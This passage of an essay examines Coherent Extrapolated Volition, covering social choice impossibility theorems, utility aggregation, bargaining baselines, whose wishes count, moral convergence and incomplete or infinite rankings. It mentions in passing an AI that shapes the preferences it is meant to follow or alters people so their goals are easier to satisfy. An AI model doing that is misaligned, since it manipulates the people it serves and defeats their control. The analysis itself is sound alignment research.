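Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about likes it at least as much as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it permits is doing nothing. This objective resembles the agreement reading of CEV, applied to one person's possible selves. Their model includes only mental states that people could actually reach, which may exclude those of extrapolated people, so it does not refute CEV. They expect adding unreachable states to require even more value judgements.

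Recent papers say more broadly that people's values are not a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if preferences form through interaction with an AI, the AI helps to produce the signals it is supposed to follow. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift" and gives it as one reason for saying that alignment is not well defined. A version of CEV fixed to one moment avoids this argument because nothing the AI does can move its target. Großmann's other objection, that people disagree about what the target should be, still applies, and they could also disagree about which moment to use.

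### People who know about the check

Even people who exist only in the AI's simulation can create a loop. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers the possibility that most of humanity, when extrapolated, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. As a check, he proposes that the AI separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and have these extrapolated contributors vote on whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to run. If they rejected it, the AI would try a modified version and put that to a vote too.

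The extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, so they know about the check. Someone who would like to hurt artificial people might therefore ask for something milder that the contributors would accept. The result of everyone's CEV would then depend on the check meant to test it. Yudkowsky describes this as an influence through "UDT", or updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers how its choices affect the outcome through other people's predictions of it.

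His solution is for the AI to remove any worry an extrapolated person has about the check, and to extrapolate them without it. The AI also removes the contributors' strategic thoughts about whether voting no would get them something better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

This breaks the loop because people's answers no longer depend on the check. But the AI has to recognise which concerns are strategic. Suppose Fred asks for less than he wanted after learning how strongly the contributors would object. The AI should restore his original request if he is trying to avoid their objections, but not if they have persuaded him. Fred may not know which it is, and the AI again needs assumptions about what counts as his real wants.

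The deletion also applies only to the checks. Facts-first people might choose character first because they predict it will produce the verdict on Steve they already want, rather than because they think it is a better way to find out what people want. An AI could try to delete that kind of reasoning too. But people can hardly judge a dynamic without considering what it would lead to, so if the AI deleted all such reasoning, they would have little basis for a choice.

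## Whether many people's idealised wishes can be combined

Suppose the AI has worked out a consistent extrapolated volition for every living person. It still has to combine billions of volitions into one, and a group can lack a coherent preference even when every member knows exactly what they want.

### Combining rankings

Ann, Bo and Cleo have to choose between a quiet future, an adventurous one and a scholarly one.

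| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Quiet | Adventurous | Scholarly |
| Bo | Adventurous | Scholarly | Quiet |
| Cleo | Scholarly | Quiet | Adventurous |

Ann and Cleo prefer quiet to adventurous, Ann and Bo prefer adventurous to scholarly, and Bo and Cleo prefer scholarly to quiet. Whichever future the AI picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. This circle appears only when they vote. Unlike the person choosing a pizza, none of them has circular preferences individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

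In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other method of voting could do better. He set five conditions for turning people's rankings into a ranking for the group:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: it always produces a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
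- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Each condition looks mild, but Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are more than two options.

Arrow imposed the first condition because people have to choose a method before they know what everyone prefers. CEV's programmers would be in that position, so the condition may be reasonable for CEV even though there is only one humanity and the method only has to work for its actual wishes. The method would also have to cope with slightly wrong estimates of what people want.

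Even so, the programmers need not prepare for every possible set of wishes. Suppose extrapolated people all placed the possible futures on the same line from cautious to daring, and each person liked a future less the further it was from their favourite in either direction. Majority voting would then never produce a circle. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that meets the other four conditions whatever people's wishes turn out to be, so it leaves open whether humanity's actual wishes can be combined.

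The agreement reading of CEV drops the second condition, because the AI may leave some futures unranked. If it ranks one future above another only when everybody does, its ranking will never be circular, but a single objector can block any ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a similar problem when he relaxed the second condition only slightly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Every remaining method let some group of people decide whenever its members agreed, and gave each member a veto.

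Yudkowsky asks for strong agreement, not unanimity, but any threshold below unanimity allows the group's preferences to form a circle if there are enough options. For example, 100 people might rank 100 futures. The first person ranks them in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Then 99 people prefer future 1 to future 2, 99 prefer future 2 to future 3, and so on, but 99 also prefer future 100 to future 1. With a threshold of 80%, five people and five futures are enough to form a circle. Such rotated rankings are unlikely in practice, but a superintelligence would be choosing between far more than 100 futures.

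Someone also has to set the threshold for how much agreement is enough. If it is very high, a few people who think death is good for us could stop the AI from curing old age, but if it is lower, nearly everyone could agree to harm a few. The AI can't ask humanity to set the threshold, because it needs one to know what humanity's answer is.

The threshold also affects stability. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might predict a whole population more reliably than it could predict any one person. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on something. But if the AI may act only when at least 80% agree, that prediction doesn't settle whether it may act.

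### Weighing how strongly people feel

Methods that use only rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes by dropping the independence condition, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The group's ranking of two options then depends partly on how people rank other options.

CEV drops independence for a different reason. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of people with strong preferences counter 60% with weak ones. If the 60% came to feel just as strongly, they would win, even though nobody had changed their ranking. So the group's choice between two options depends on how strongly people feel as well as which option they prefer.

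To weigh strength in this way, the AI has to compare one person's feelings with another's. If people within each group care equally, the 10% outweigh the 60% only if each of them cares more than six times as much. The AI needs to know whether a change matters more to one person than to another, but not who is happier overall.

Arrow doubted that comparisons of utility between people mean anything. He described utility as "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and saw no sense in adding one person's to another's. Yudkowsky gives more weight to wishes that people support with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". These two measures can conflict, since a furious football fan would rank above a calm monk on the first and below on the second.

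*(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) describes how the economist Amartya Sen replaced Arrow's rankings with utility functions, which also record how strong each person's preferences are. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains if these strengths can't be compared between people.

A utility function has no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all Bo's utilities by a thousand, or adding five to each, changes none of his preferences, so neither change may affect the method's result. If Bo's utilities for two futures are 0 and 1, they could equally well be 0 and 1,000, or 0 and 0.001. If the method compares those futures using only people's utilities for them, it can't use the size of the gap. It can use only the order in which each person ranks them, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

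In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what form a group's utility must take under three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles consistently, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Under the third assumption, the group's utility W depends only on the members' utilities. A 50% chance of an outcome counts half as much as the certainty of it, both for each member and for the group, so W must be a linear function of the members' utilities. This means W is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that makes no difference.

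The proof doesn't fix the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that justifications for combining preferences typically assume that utilities are comparable between people, and cites Harsanyi's work as an example. Without that assumption, "equal weights" has no definite meaning. Suppose Ann values three futures, x, y and z, at 1, 0.8 and 0, while Bo values them at 0, 0.4 and 1.

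| Scales | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | y |
| Bo's numbers tripled | 1 | 2 | 3 | z |
| Ann's numbers tripled | 3 | 2.8 | 1 | x |

Ann and Bo would each make the same choices in all three rows, even between gambles. Their extrapolated volitions are definite, but any of the three futures could maximise the sum.

A rough comparison may still be enough. The compromise y has the highest total as long as one unit of Bo's utility counts for more than half and less than four thirds of one unit of Ann's. Sen argued that people can often make such partial comparisons. His example was the burning of Rome, where it seems safe to say that Nero's pleasure did not outweigh everyone else's losses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also suggests using partial comparability. If a future full of paperclips is worth −10 to both Ann and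 Bo, it comes last under any positive weights.

Another reply is to put everyone on the same scale by a rule. For example, the AI could give each person's worst option 0 and their best 1. Ann's and Bo's numbers already have this form, so y wins. Now add a fourth future, v, which nobody would choose. It is worth 0.5 to Ann, but −4 to Bo on his old scale. Bo's utilities now run from −4 to 1, so the rule rescales them, and x, y and z become worth 0.8, 0.88 and 1 to him. The totals for x, y and z are then 1.8, 1.68 and 1, so adding a future that Bo dreads has changed the winner from the compromise, y, to x.

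A rule that gives everyone's utilities the same variance across the options also switches from y to x when v is added. This is a serious problem for a superintelligence, which could bring about futures far worse than anything most people have imagined. Someone would have to decide which of those futures to include among the options.

Rules like these also measure the strength of a wish against the same person's other wishes, not against other people's feelings. Yudkowsky's 10% could still win. For example, if the matter covers half the scale for each of 10 people and a twentieth for each of 60 others, the totals are 5 and 3. But someone who cares mildly about everything has the same total influence as someone who cares deeply about everything. That may well be fair, but it is a choice about fairness, and different rules reflect different choices.

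### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities that everyone accepts. A further problem arises when people disagree about what is likely as well as what is good.

Suppose that Ann and Bo share a valley and are considering letting a historian decide whose family owned it first. The winner would get the whole valley. Compared with sharing, winning would raise either person's utility by 1, and losing would lower it by 2. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and wants to go ahead. But only one can win, so their total utility will change by 1 − 2 = −1 whatever the historian finds. An AI that gives their utilities equal weight must therefore reject a plan that they both support.

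Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this difficulty is general. They studied methods that combine people's beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, combine their values into one utility function. No such method can respect every unanimous preference without letting one person dictate the group's beliefs or its values. In 1995 Philippe Mongin obtained a similar result without assuming that beliefs and values are combined separately. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, a group that chooses consistently can respect every unanimous preference only by copying one member's preferences.

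CEV deals with this better than an ordinary vote. If Ann and Bo knew more, they might agree on the chance that Ann will win. Ann would want the historian's decision only if that chance were above two thirds, and Bo only if it were below one third, so they could no longer both want it. Their agreement depended on at least one of them being badly mistaken. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", and an AI that corrects mistakes has good reason to ignore it.

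This solution works only if shared information leads to shared beliefs. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. They could still agree to build an AI that settles the question using probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses. Agreement about the answer is plausible in this case, because measurements would soon outweigh any difference in the scientists' starting assumptions. It is less plausible for questions that evidence may never settle, such as whether a computer copy of a person would be conscious. People who started with different assumptions could learn everything the AI knew and still disagree.

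The AI could give all the extrapolated people its own probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply again, but the programmers would settle these questions for everyone by choosing the AI's starting assumptions.

### Negotiating instead of adding

The parliament that Muehlhauser and Williamson propose for one person's possible selves could also represent different people. Yudkowsky discusses this version on Arbital. Nick Bostrom designed the original for a person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Each delegate has limited influence and can use more of it on the decisions that matter most to them. If a few people strongly want to protect animals and the rest hardly care, the few can win on that issue by giving way on others. The AI doesn't have to compare one person's feelings with another's, because everyone starts with the same influence.

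Delegates also need to know what happens if they fail to agree, because none of them will accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal. In Bostrom's original proposal, this *baseline* is that a delegate is picked at random to be dictator. Thomas Cederborg, who studies proposed goals for AI, objected that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants to hurt others.

Suppose that 99% of people would use a dictatorship to give everyone a future worth 1, while the other 1% would inflict −100 on everybody else. For the 99%, the baseline is worth

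0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. In a note he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that such people "can steal the entire future". He considers this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline, but doesn't propose another.

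More generally, if the worst outcome is −H, the baseline becomes worthless to everyone else when the would-be torturers reach a fraction 1/(1 + H) of the population. This is just under 1% when H is 100, and about one person in 10,000 when H is 10,000. The problem hardly arises in Bostrom's original setting, since few people take seriously an ethical theory on which the goal is to thwart other theories. But among eight billion people, some may well want to make others suffer, and a superintelligence could cause suffering on a vast scale.

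In the extreme case where the 1% want exactly the opposite of what everyone else wants, the baseline alone determines the outcome, because no deal can be better than the baseline for both sides. The parliament can then only give the 99% a future worth what they would get without a deal. In the table, that is 0 if the baseline is that nothing changes, and 0.99 if it is an equal share for each person.

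| What happens without a deal | What the future is worth to the 99% |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person becomes dictator | −0.01 |
| The AI shuts down | 0 |
| Everyone gets an equal share of resources, and nobody may use theirs to hurt others | 0.99 |
| The majority decides | 1 |

People's wishes and their influence in the parliament are the same in every row. Shutting down lets 1% of people veto every improvement, even though it sounds cautious. Equal shares would require the programmers to define harm, which the extrapolation might otherwise have done. Majority rule looks best here, but it would let 51% of people have the other 49% hurt for mild amusement.

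Extrapolation might remove the problem, since people who knew more and were more like the people they wished to be might no longer want to hurt anyone. If it doesn't, the AI could leave such wishes out. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a fallback for use if the project's contributors reject everyone's CEV. It excludes the parts of people that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. He thinks this has a kind of poetic justice, because people who see nothing wrong with acting unilaterally can't complain when others unilaterally exclude them. That is a good reply to a would-be tyrant, but it means that part of the goal comes from a moral test that the programmers chose and the excluded would have voted against.

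### Whose wishes count

Before the AI can combine people's wishes, someone has to decide whose wishes to include. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists this question of standing among those that social choice methods seem unable to settle. People can't settle it by voting, because they would first have to decide who could vote.

Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority of living humans decide whether to include chimpanzees in a later round. On Arbital, he gives three reasons for not including all mammals from the start. First, the programmers could be wrong to include them, and if including them is right, extrapolated humans will decide to do it anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might have horrifying wishes, such as ruling over other animals that suffer. Third, people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them.

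Yudkowsky recognises that the first two reasons could equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The builders might also be wrong to include everyone else, and strangers might also have horrifying wishes. To avoid this conclusion, he argues that living humans are a *focal point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Living people can help the project, allow it to proceed or object to being left out. The physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, will not, Yudkowsky writes, "rise from the grave and rebuke us". The extrapolated people can still include him if they think that would be fair.

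Young children and members of uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Arbital includes them. Yudkowsky gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons also apply to many animals.

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that there is no obvious choice of whose wishes to count or how to weight them. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's current influence. Dennis would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every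 researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to avoid conflict, it might be more natural to give each of them enough influence to keep them cooperating.

These choices could produce very different results. More than 100 billion people have probably lived and died, so under Dennis's proposal the living would have less than a tenth of the votes. Evelyn's proposal faces impossibility theorems about populations, such as those in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Another difficulty is that the AI's own decisions affect who will be born.

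Starting with living humans and letting them add others may not give the same result as starting with a larger group, because each group might vote to keep itself as it is. Yudkowsky accepts that if humanity split into two coherent blocs of 80% and 20%, the larger might vote to exclude the smaller.

Babies are a problem even if everyone agrees to include them. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating a six-month-old from its present mind alone might turn it into a "super-infant" rather than an adult, because only its parents have the idea that it should grow into an adult. If the AI instead extrapolates the baby along the path its parents have in mind, the baby's vote may largely repeat theirs, which would give people with large families extra votes.

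The programmers could make the extrapolation base definite by stipulation. "Everyone alive at noon on the first of January" is clear enough, apart from a few hard cases such as patients with no brain activity. But the word "humanity" in the original definition doesn't determine which stipulation they should make. If one choice stands out as the obvious one to agree on, people have a good reason to accept it, but that doesn't show that the other choices would be misreadings of CEV.

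### Whether people would come to agree

These choices would matter less if people's extrapolated wishes were similar. If everyone ranked the possible futures the same way, any positive weights would put the same future first, and it wouldn't matter who became dictator.

Yudkowsky expects some convergence because many disagreements have causes that extrapolation would correct. People may disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts or haven't found a good solution to a shared problem. They may also be acting on impulses they wish were weaker, or on desires they wouldn't want the AI to count.

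He also suggests that when people's wishes are combined, hatred cancels out and love adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This works when two groups hate each other about equally, but if nearly everyone despises the same small minority, their hatred adds up too.

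In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the research organisation Forethought examines the case for convergence in more detail and is mostly sceptical. It asks whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, and it assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. CEV on the agreement reading requires much less than this.

People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought argues that this agreement may not last once people have plenty of them, because they are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both start by curing diseases. With much more power, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any wishes left to satisfy. The second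 would consider that a poor life.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so any agreement between them now may not last as they reflect more. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions, and who are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would allow an AI to extrapolate further if people's wishes didn't cohere at first. Whether more reflection would increase agreement depends on whether something leads people towards the same conclusions. People who study arithmetic for longer agree more, because they can correct their mistakes against right answers.

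Forethought doubts that ethics will work like this. If there are objective moral truths, people might all come to believe them but find them too alien to act on. If there are none, people who had removed every factual and logical error would still have to decide how to trade one good against another, how much weight to give their first intuitions, and how far from their present views they are willing to go. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would need to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

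Some historical evidence, however, suggests that people's values can converge. Views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have moved in a similar direction in many countries. The World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialise and then become knowledge-based, their values tend to become more secular and more focused on self-expression. If education or better arguments caused these changes, extrapolation should produce more of them.

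However, Forethought gives other explanations for the trend. It might be an accident of which countries industrialised first, or liberal values might suit industrial economies and lose that advantage when human labour is no longer needed. People also have strong reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

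Conformity is a particular problem for the clause "had grown up farther together". An AI that simulated people living together for centuries might well find that they came to agree. Some would have persuaded each other, but others might have given in to pressure or stopped hearing about the alternatives. The AI couldn't tell which had happened from the agreement alone, so it would again have to distinguish learning from manipulation.

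These arguments are much stronger against agreement on the best possible future than against agreement on what to do first. Forethought itself describes two moral views that both begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Only later must each give up its own ideal to satisfy the other's. An AI on the agreement reading could stop at that point, but one that had to maximise a single utility function would need to choose how to continue.

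People may not need to agree if there are enough resources to satisfy them all. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want an apple. They conflict if there is one apple, but not if there are two. Forethought considers trade between people with different values the most likely route to a very good future. For instance, people with ordinary values could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wanted.

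Such a bargain works only if neither group minds what the other does with its share. Someone who wants no one anywhere to suffer can't be satisfied with a galaxy of their own while others torture people in the next one. The size of each share also depends on what each group could expect without a deal, so someone must choose that baseline even for a trade that everyone accepts.

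## Whether the combined wishes can be maximised

Even if the programmers settled whose wishes count and how to combine them, an AI told to maximise CEV would still have to score every possible future and bring about the one with the highest score. Humanity's combined wishes might be definite but not supply these scores, just as someone can have definite tastes in music without having a favourite song.

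### What a utility function requires

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences fit a utility function. They considered preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. In its usual modern form, their theory has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
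- *Continuity*: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it stays at least as good when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four behaves as if they gave each outcome a number and chose the gamble with the highest average.

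A combined volition could violate any of the axioms. Ann, Bo and Cleo's majority votes violated transitivity because they formed a cycle. Continuity fails if people would refuse any risk of some outcome, however small the risk and however large the reward. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would replace the initial dynamic with something that has a Bill of Rights "ruling out deadly darknesses". If that ban were absolute, a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking it would outweigh every possible benefit, and no ordinary utility function can represent such a preference. The AI could instead rank actions by their risk of breaking the ban and use other considerations only to break ties. But two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the other considerations would almost never matter.

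Independence can conflict with fairness. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers two people who want different juices when a helper can bring only one kind, and suggests flipping a coin "or something" to decide who wins. If it is equally good for either person to win, independence implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving one of them their choice, so the AI has no reason to toss it. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer can save the axiom by counting winning a fair toss and being picked by the AI as different outcomes. Whether they are different depends on what people care about, as it did for the person with circular pizza preferences.

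Completeness is the axiom of expected utility theory that economists and philosophers have doubted most. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote the theory's founders, who thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, who made the first systematic study of the theory without completeness in 1962, thought that all the axioms described real people badly, but completeness was the only one he found hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose. CEV gives another reason to doubt completeness, since half of the informed Freds may prefer the island and half the city.

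### A procedure that does not maximise

The rules in the 2004 paper do not describe a maximiser. Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'", and thought it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it. He also wanted a young AI to leave options open and not to guess when people's wishes are too chaotic. Instead, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

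No utility function over outcomes fits rules like these. Suppose the AI needs 80% agreement before it changes anything, and 70% of people prefer future Y to future X. The AI then leaves the world heading for whichever of the two it was already heading for. Even with people's wishes unchanged, its choice depends on the starting point as well as on how good the outcomes are.

Yudkowsky soon dropped most of these rules from the starting procedure, but he still did not want an AI with a fixed utility function. He explained why in a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, which uses an early name for CEV. He considered the naive view that people maximise utility functions and that the programmers should copy those functions into the AI. Even on this view, he would not give the AI the separate goal of satisfying people's utility functions, because it could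 alter people to make their functions easy to satisfy.

Yudkowsky then rejects the naive view, because people do not maximise expected utility. He concludes that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, a more general question than what it would *want*. The AI would treat its own decision process as an approximation to humanity's, rather than treat humanity's wishes as an external target. He points out that the utility axioms were originally about decisions. If someone's decisions are consistent enough, an observer can summarise them with a utility function and call the result what the person wants.

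This answers the objection that people have no utility functions to copy. However, a decision process can be inconsistent, so the AI might inherit circular or conflicting decisions. Yudkowsky also wrote that he was not sure how to formally define the step from a human decision process to a simplified version that an AI could use.

Yudkowsky later remarked that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of extrapolated volitions, which also covers cases where extrapolation could lead to several different results. In those cases, he wants the AI to keep acceptable routes open and "not try to decide itself". This is a reasonable policy, but an AI following it would still have to choose among the many ways of keeping routes open.

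### Choosing without a complete ranking

The rule of acting only where wishes agree can be stated exactly. McCarthy and colleagues represent an incomplete preference by a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set assigns it at least as high a value. They prove that such a set exists for any transitive preference between gambles that satisfies independence and a form of continuity, provided the basic outcomes can be put in a numbered list.

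*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as what several complete preferences agree on, and notes that a single decision maker may consist of several agents. In CEV, the utility functions representing those complete preferences could come from different versions of Fred, different construals, or different weights on people's wishes. A function is *admissible* if the definition of CEV gives no reason to exclude it. Suppose there are two admissible functions and four options.

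| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both functions place D last. But the first ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B, so the partial order leaves A and B unranked against each other. It also leaves C unranked against both of them.

The AI could add the two scores to get a complete ranking. With equal weights, A, B and C then tie. If the first function has 51% of the weight, B scores 3.04, A scores 3 and C scores 2.96, so B wins. If it has 49%, C wins. The compromise, A, never wins outright. A tiny error in the weights can therefore switch the AI's choice between the two extremes, B and C, so this method fails Hadamard's test of stability.

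Amartya Sen distinguished a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. In the table, A, B and C are all maximal, but none is best. On Sen's account, someone who chooses a maximal option is still maximising, so an AI could maximise in this sense without a utility function. Sen's example was the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. Either haystack would have been a reasonable choice, and starving was worse than both.

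An AI pursuing CEV could make the donkey's mistake. Suppose D is what happens if the AI shuts down. If it shuts down because it can't rank A, B and C, it has chosen the only option that scores badly on both functions. Shutting down is safe only if the world would be acceptable without the AI's help.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley considers what an AI might do when its options are unranked. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the deadlock. He thinks none of these is ideal. Yudkowsky's wish to keep options open suggests that the AI should prevent D and let people choose among the other options. This works when the choice can wait and people can make it without the AI's influence.

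Choosing unbeaten options one at a time can also leave the AI with a worse option than it started with. Suppose the AI has A and can swap it for B. It can't rank them, so it may swap. It can then swap B for a new option, E, which scores 2 on both functions. It can't rank B and E either, so it may swap again. It now has E, which scores lower than A on both functions. The AI can avoid this by remembering its past options and refusing any option worse than one it gave up. Eckersley also suggests that an AI may need to keep records of its past choices to avoid circular preferences.

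A partial order also gives less guidance as the number of admissible functions increases. If two functions score 1,000 options independently and at random, only seven or eight options will be unbeaten on average. With ten functions, about three quarters will be unbeaten. People's wishes are not random, and a future full of paperclips would probably score badly on every function. But each disputed choice in the definition of CEV can add functions to the set, so the AI may be able to rule out disasters but little else.

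### Whether any result could count against CEV

If the admissible functions agreed on nothing, the AI would have nothing to act on. Yudkowsky would then suspect a silly interpretation, because he thinks there must be some way to help a large group of people. He argues that an AI could at least give the starving ones pizza with a topping they like, and that any definition of helping that excludes this is wrong.

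If programmers reject every interpretation of extrapolated volition on which people's wishes fail to cohere, the success of the last one doesn't show that humanity's wishes are coherent. Similarly, it is reasonable to blame a thermometer that reads 40°C in a snowstorm, but if someone throws away every thermometer until one gives the expected reading, that reading is no further evidence that it is cold.

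The surviving interpretation might still be informative about other questions. But passing a test with a known answer is weak evidence that it is, because a program that prevented paperclips and otherwise did whatever the programmers liked would also pass.

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that if every reasonable-sounding construal failed to cohere, people might need an entirely different notion of helping. A result could therefore count against CEV in principle, but someone could always suggest another reasonable-sounding construal, and he doesn't list the ones that count.

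The 2004 paper comes closer to a real test, because the AI may try only a few candidates before it must conclude that humanity wants nothing coherent. The AI may search only for coherence, and it must accept a result that is good enough. Yudkowsky also wants a "Last Judge", a person who checks whether the outcome makes sense before the AI acts.

Programmers could make this test stronger by writing down, before running it, which construals are acceptable and which results would make them abandon CEV. If they can add construals after each failure, no result can refute the claim that people's wishes cohere.

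### When every option has a better one

Even a complete set of preferences with a well-behaved utility function may not determine what the AI should do, because there may be no best option. Suppose the AI can prepare for any positive whole number of years before it acts, and that acting after n years is worth 1 − 1/n. Acting after one year is worth 0, after two years 0.5, and after ten years 0.9. Each extra year increases the value, so no number of years is best. An AI that refused to act while a better option existed would prepare for ever and achieve nothing.

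Sen's distinction doesn't help here, because for every option there is a better one. But the case is easy to handle if the AI may satisfice. After 1,000 years the value is within 0.001 of a limit that no option can reach, so the AI loses almost nothing by stopping then. Different stopping rules give different answers, but these differ very little in value. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want CEV to satisfice.

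Satisficing is harder to justify if acting after n years is worth n. Value then has no upper limit to approach, so stopping at any point gives up an unlimited amount of it. A transitive ranking of finitely many options always leaves at least one unbeaten. An AI with limited time, energy and memory can carry out only finitely many distinct plans, so it may never face a choice with no best option in practice. But such cases show that having a utility function does not guarantee that an AI can maximise it.

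### Ranking futures that never end

An infinite future raises a different problem, because the AI may be unable to write down a suitable ranking. Suppose each generation's welfare is a number between 0 and 1, and the generations go on for ever. The AI can't rank futures by adding up welfare, because a future in which every generation has 1 and a future in which every generation has 0.5 both have an infinite total, though the first is clearly better.

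Giving later generations less weight makes the totals finite. But if each generation counts for 99% as much as the one before, the 101st counts for only about 37% as much as the first. Philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick have argued that when people live doesn't affect how much their happiness matters. Extrapolated people might agree, and then want a ranking that satisfies two demands. *Fairness* requires that swapping the welfare of any two generations makes no difference to a future's rank. *Respect for improvements* requires that a future ranks higher if every generation is better off.

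The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete, transitive rankings satisfying both demands exist. His proof starts with a partial order that ranks only the clear cases, then extends it to every pair. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule. The proof therefore gives no procedure for comparing two futures.

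Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that some versions of mathematics contain no complete ranking of infinite utility streams that is fair and respects improvements. These versions drop the full axiom of choice but keep nearly everything economists use. He concludes that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so a better proof would not provide one. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, shows by a different route that a fair ranking that respects improvements is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. Zame also reports a proof by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that no utility function can represent a complete ranking of this kind.

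Zame argued that any fair ranking would leave almost every pair of futures without a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, showing that some complete, fair rankings have a strict winner in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems still hold, so nobody can tell an AI, for every pair, which future such a ranking places higher.

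"A fair and complete ranking of infinite futures" doesn't pick out one ranking, because Svensson's partial order can be extended in many ways, and requiring fairness and completeness doesn't determine which extension to use. This is a worse problem than uncomputability, since an uncomputable question can still have one right answer, as Turing's question about whether a program will stop does.

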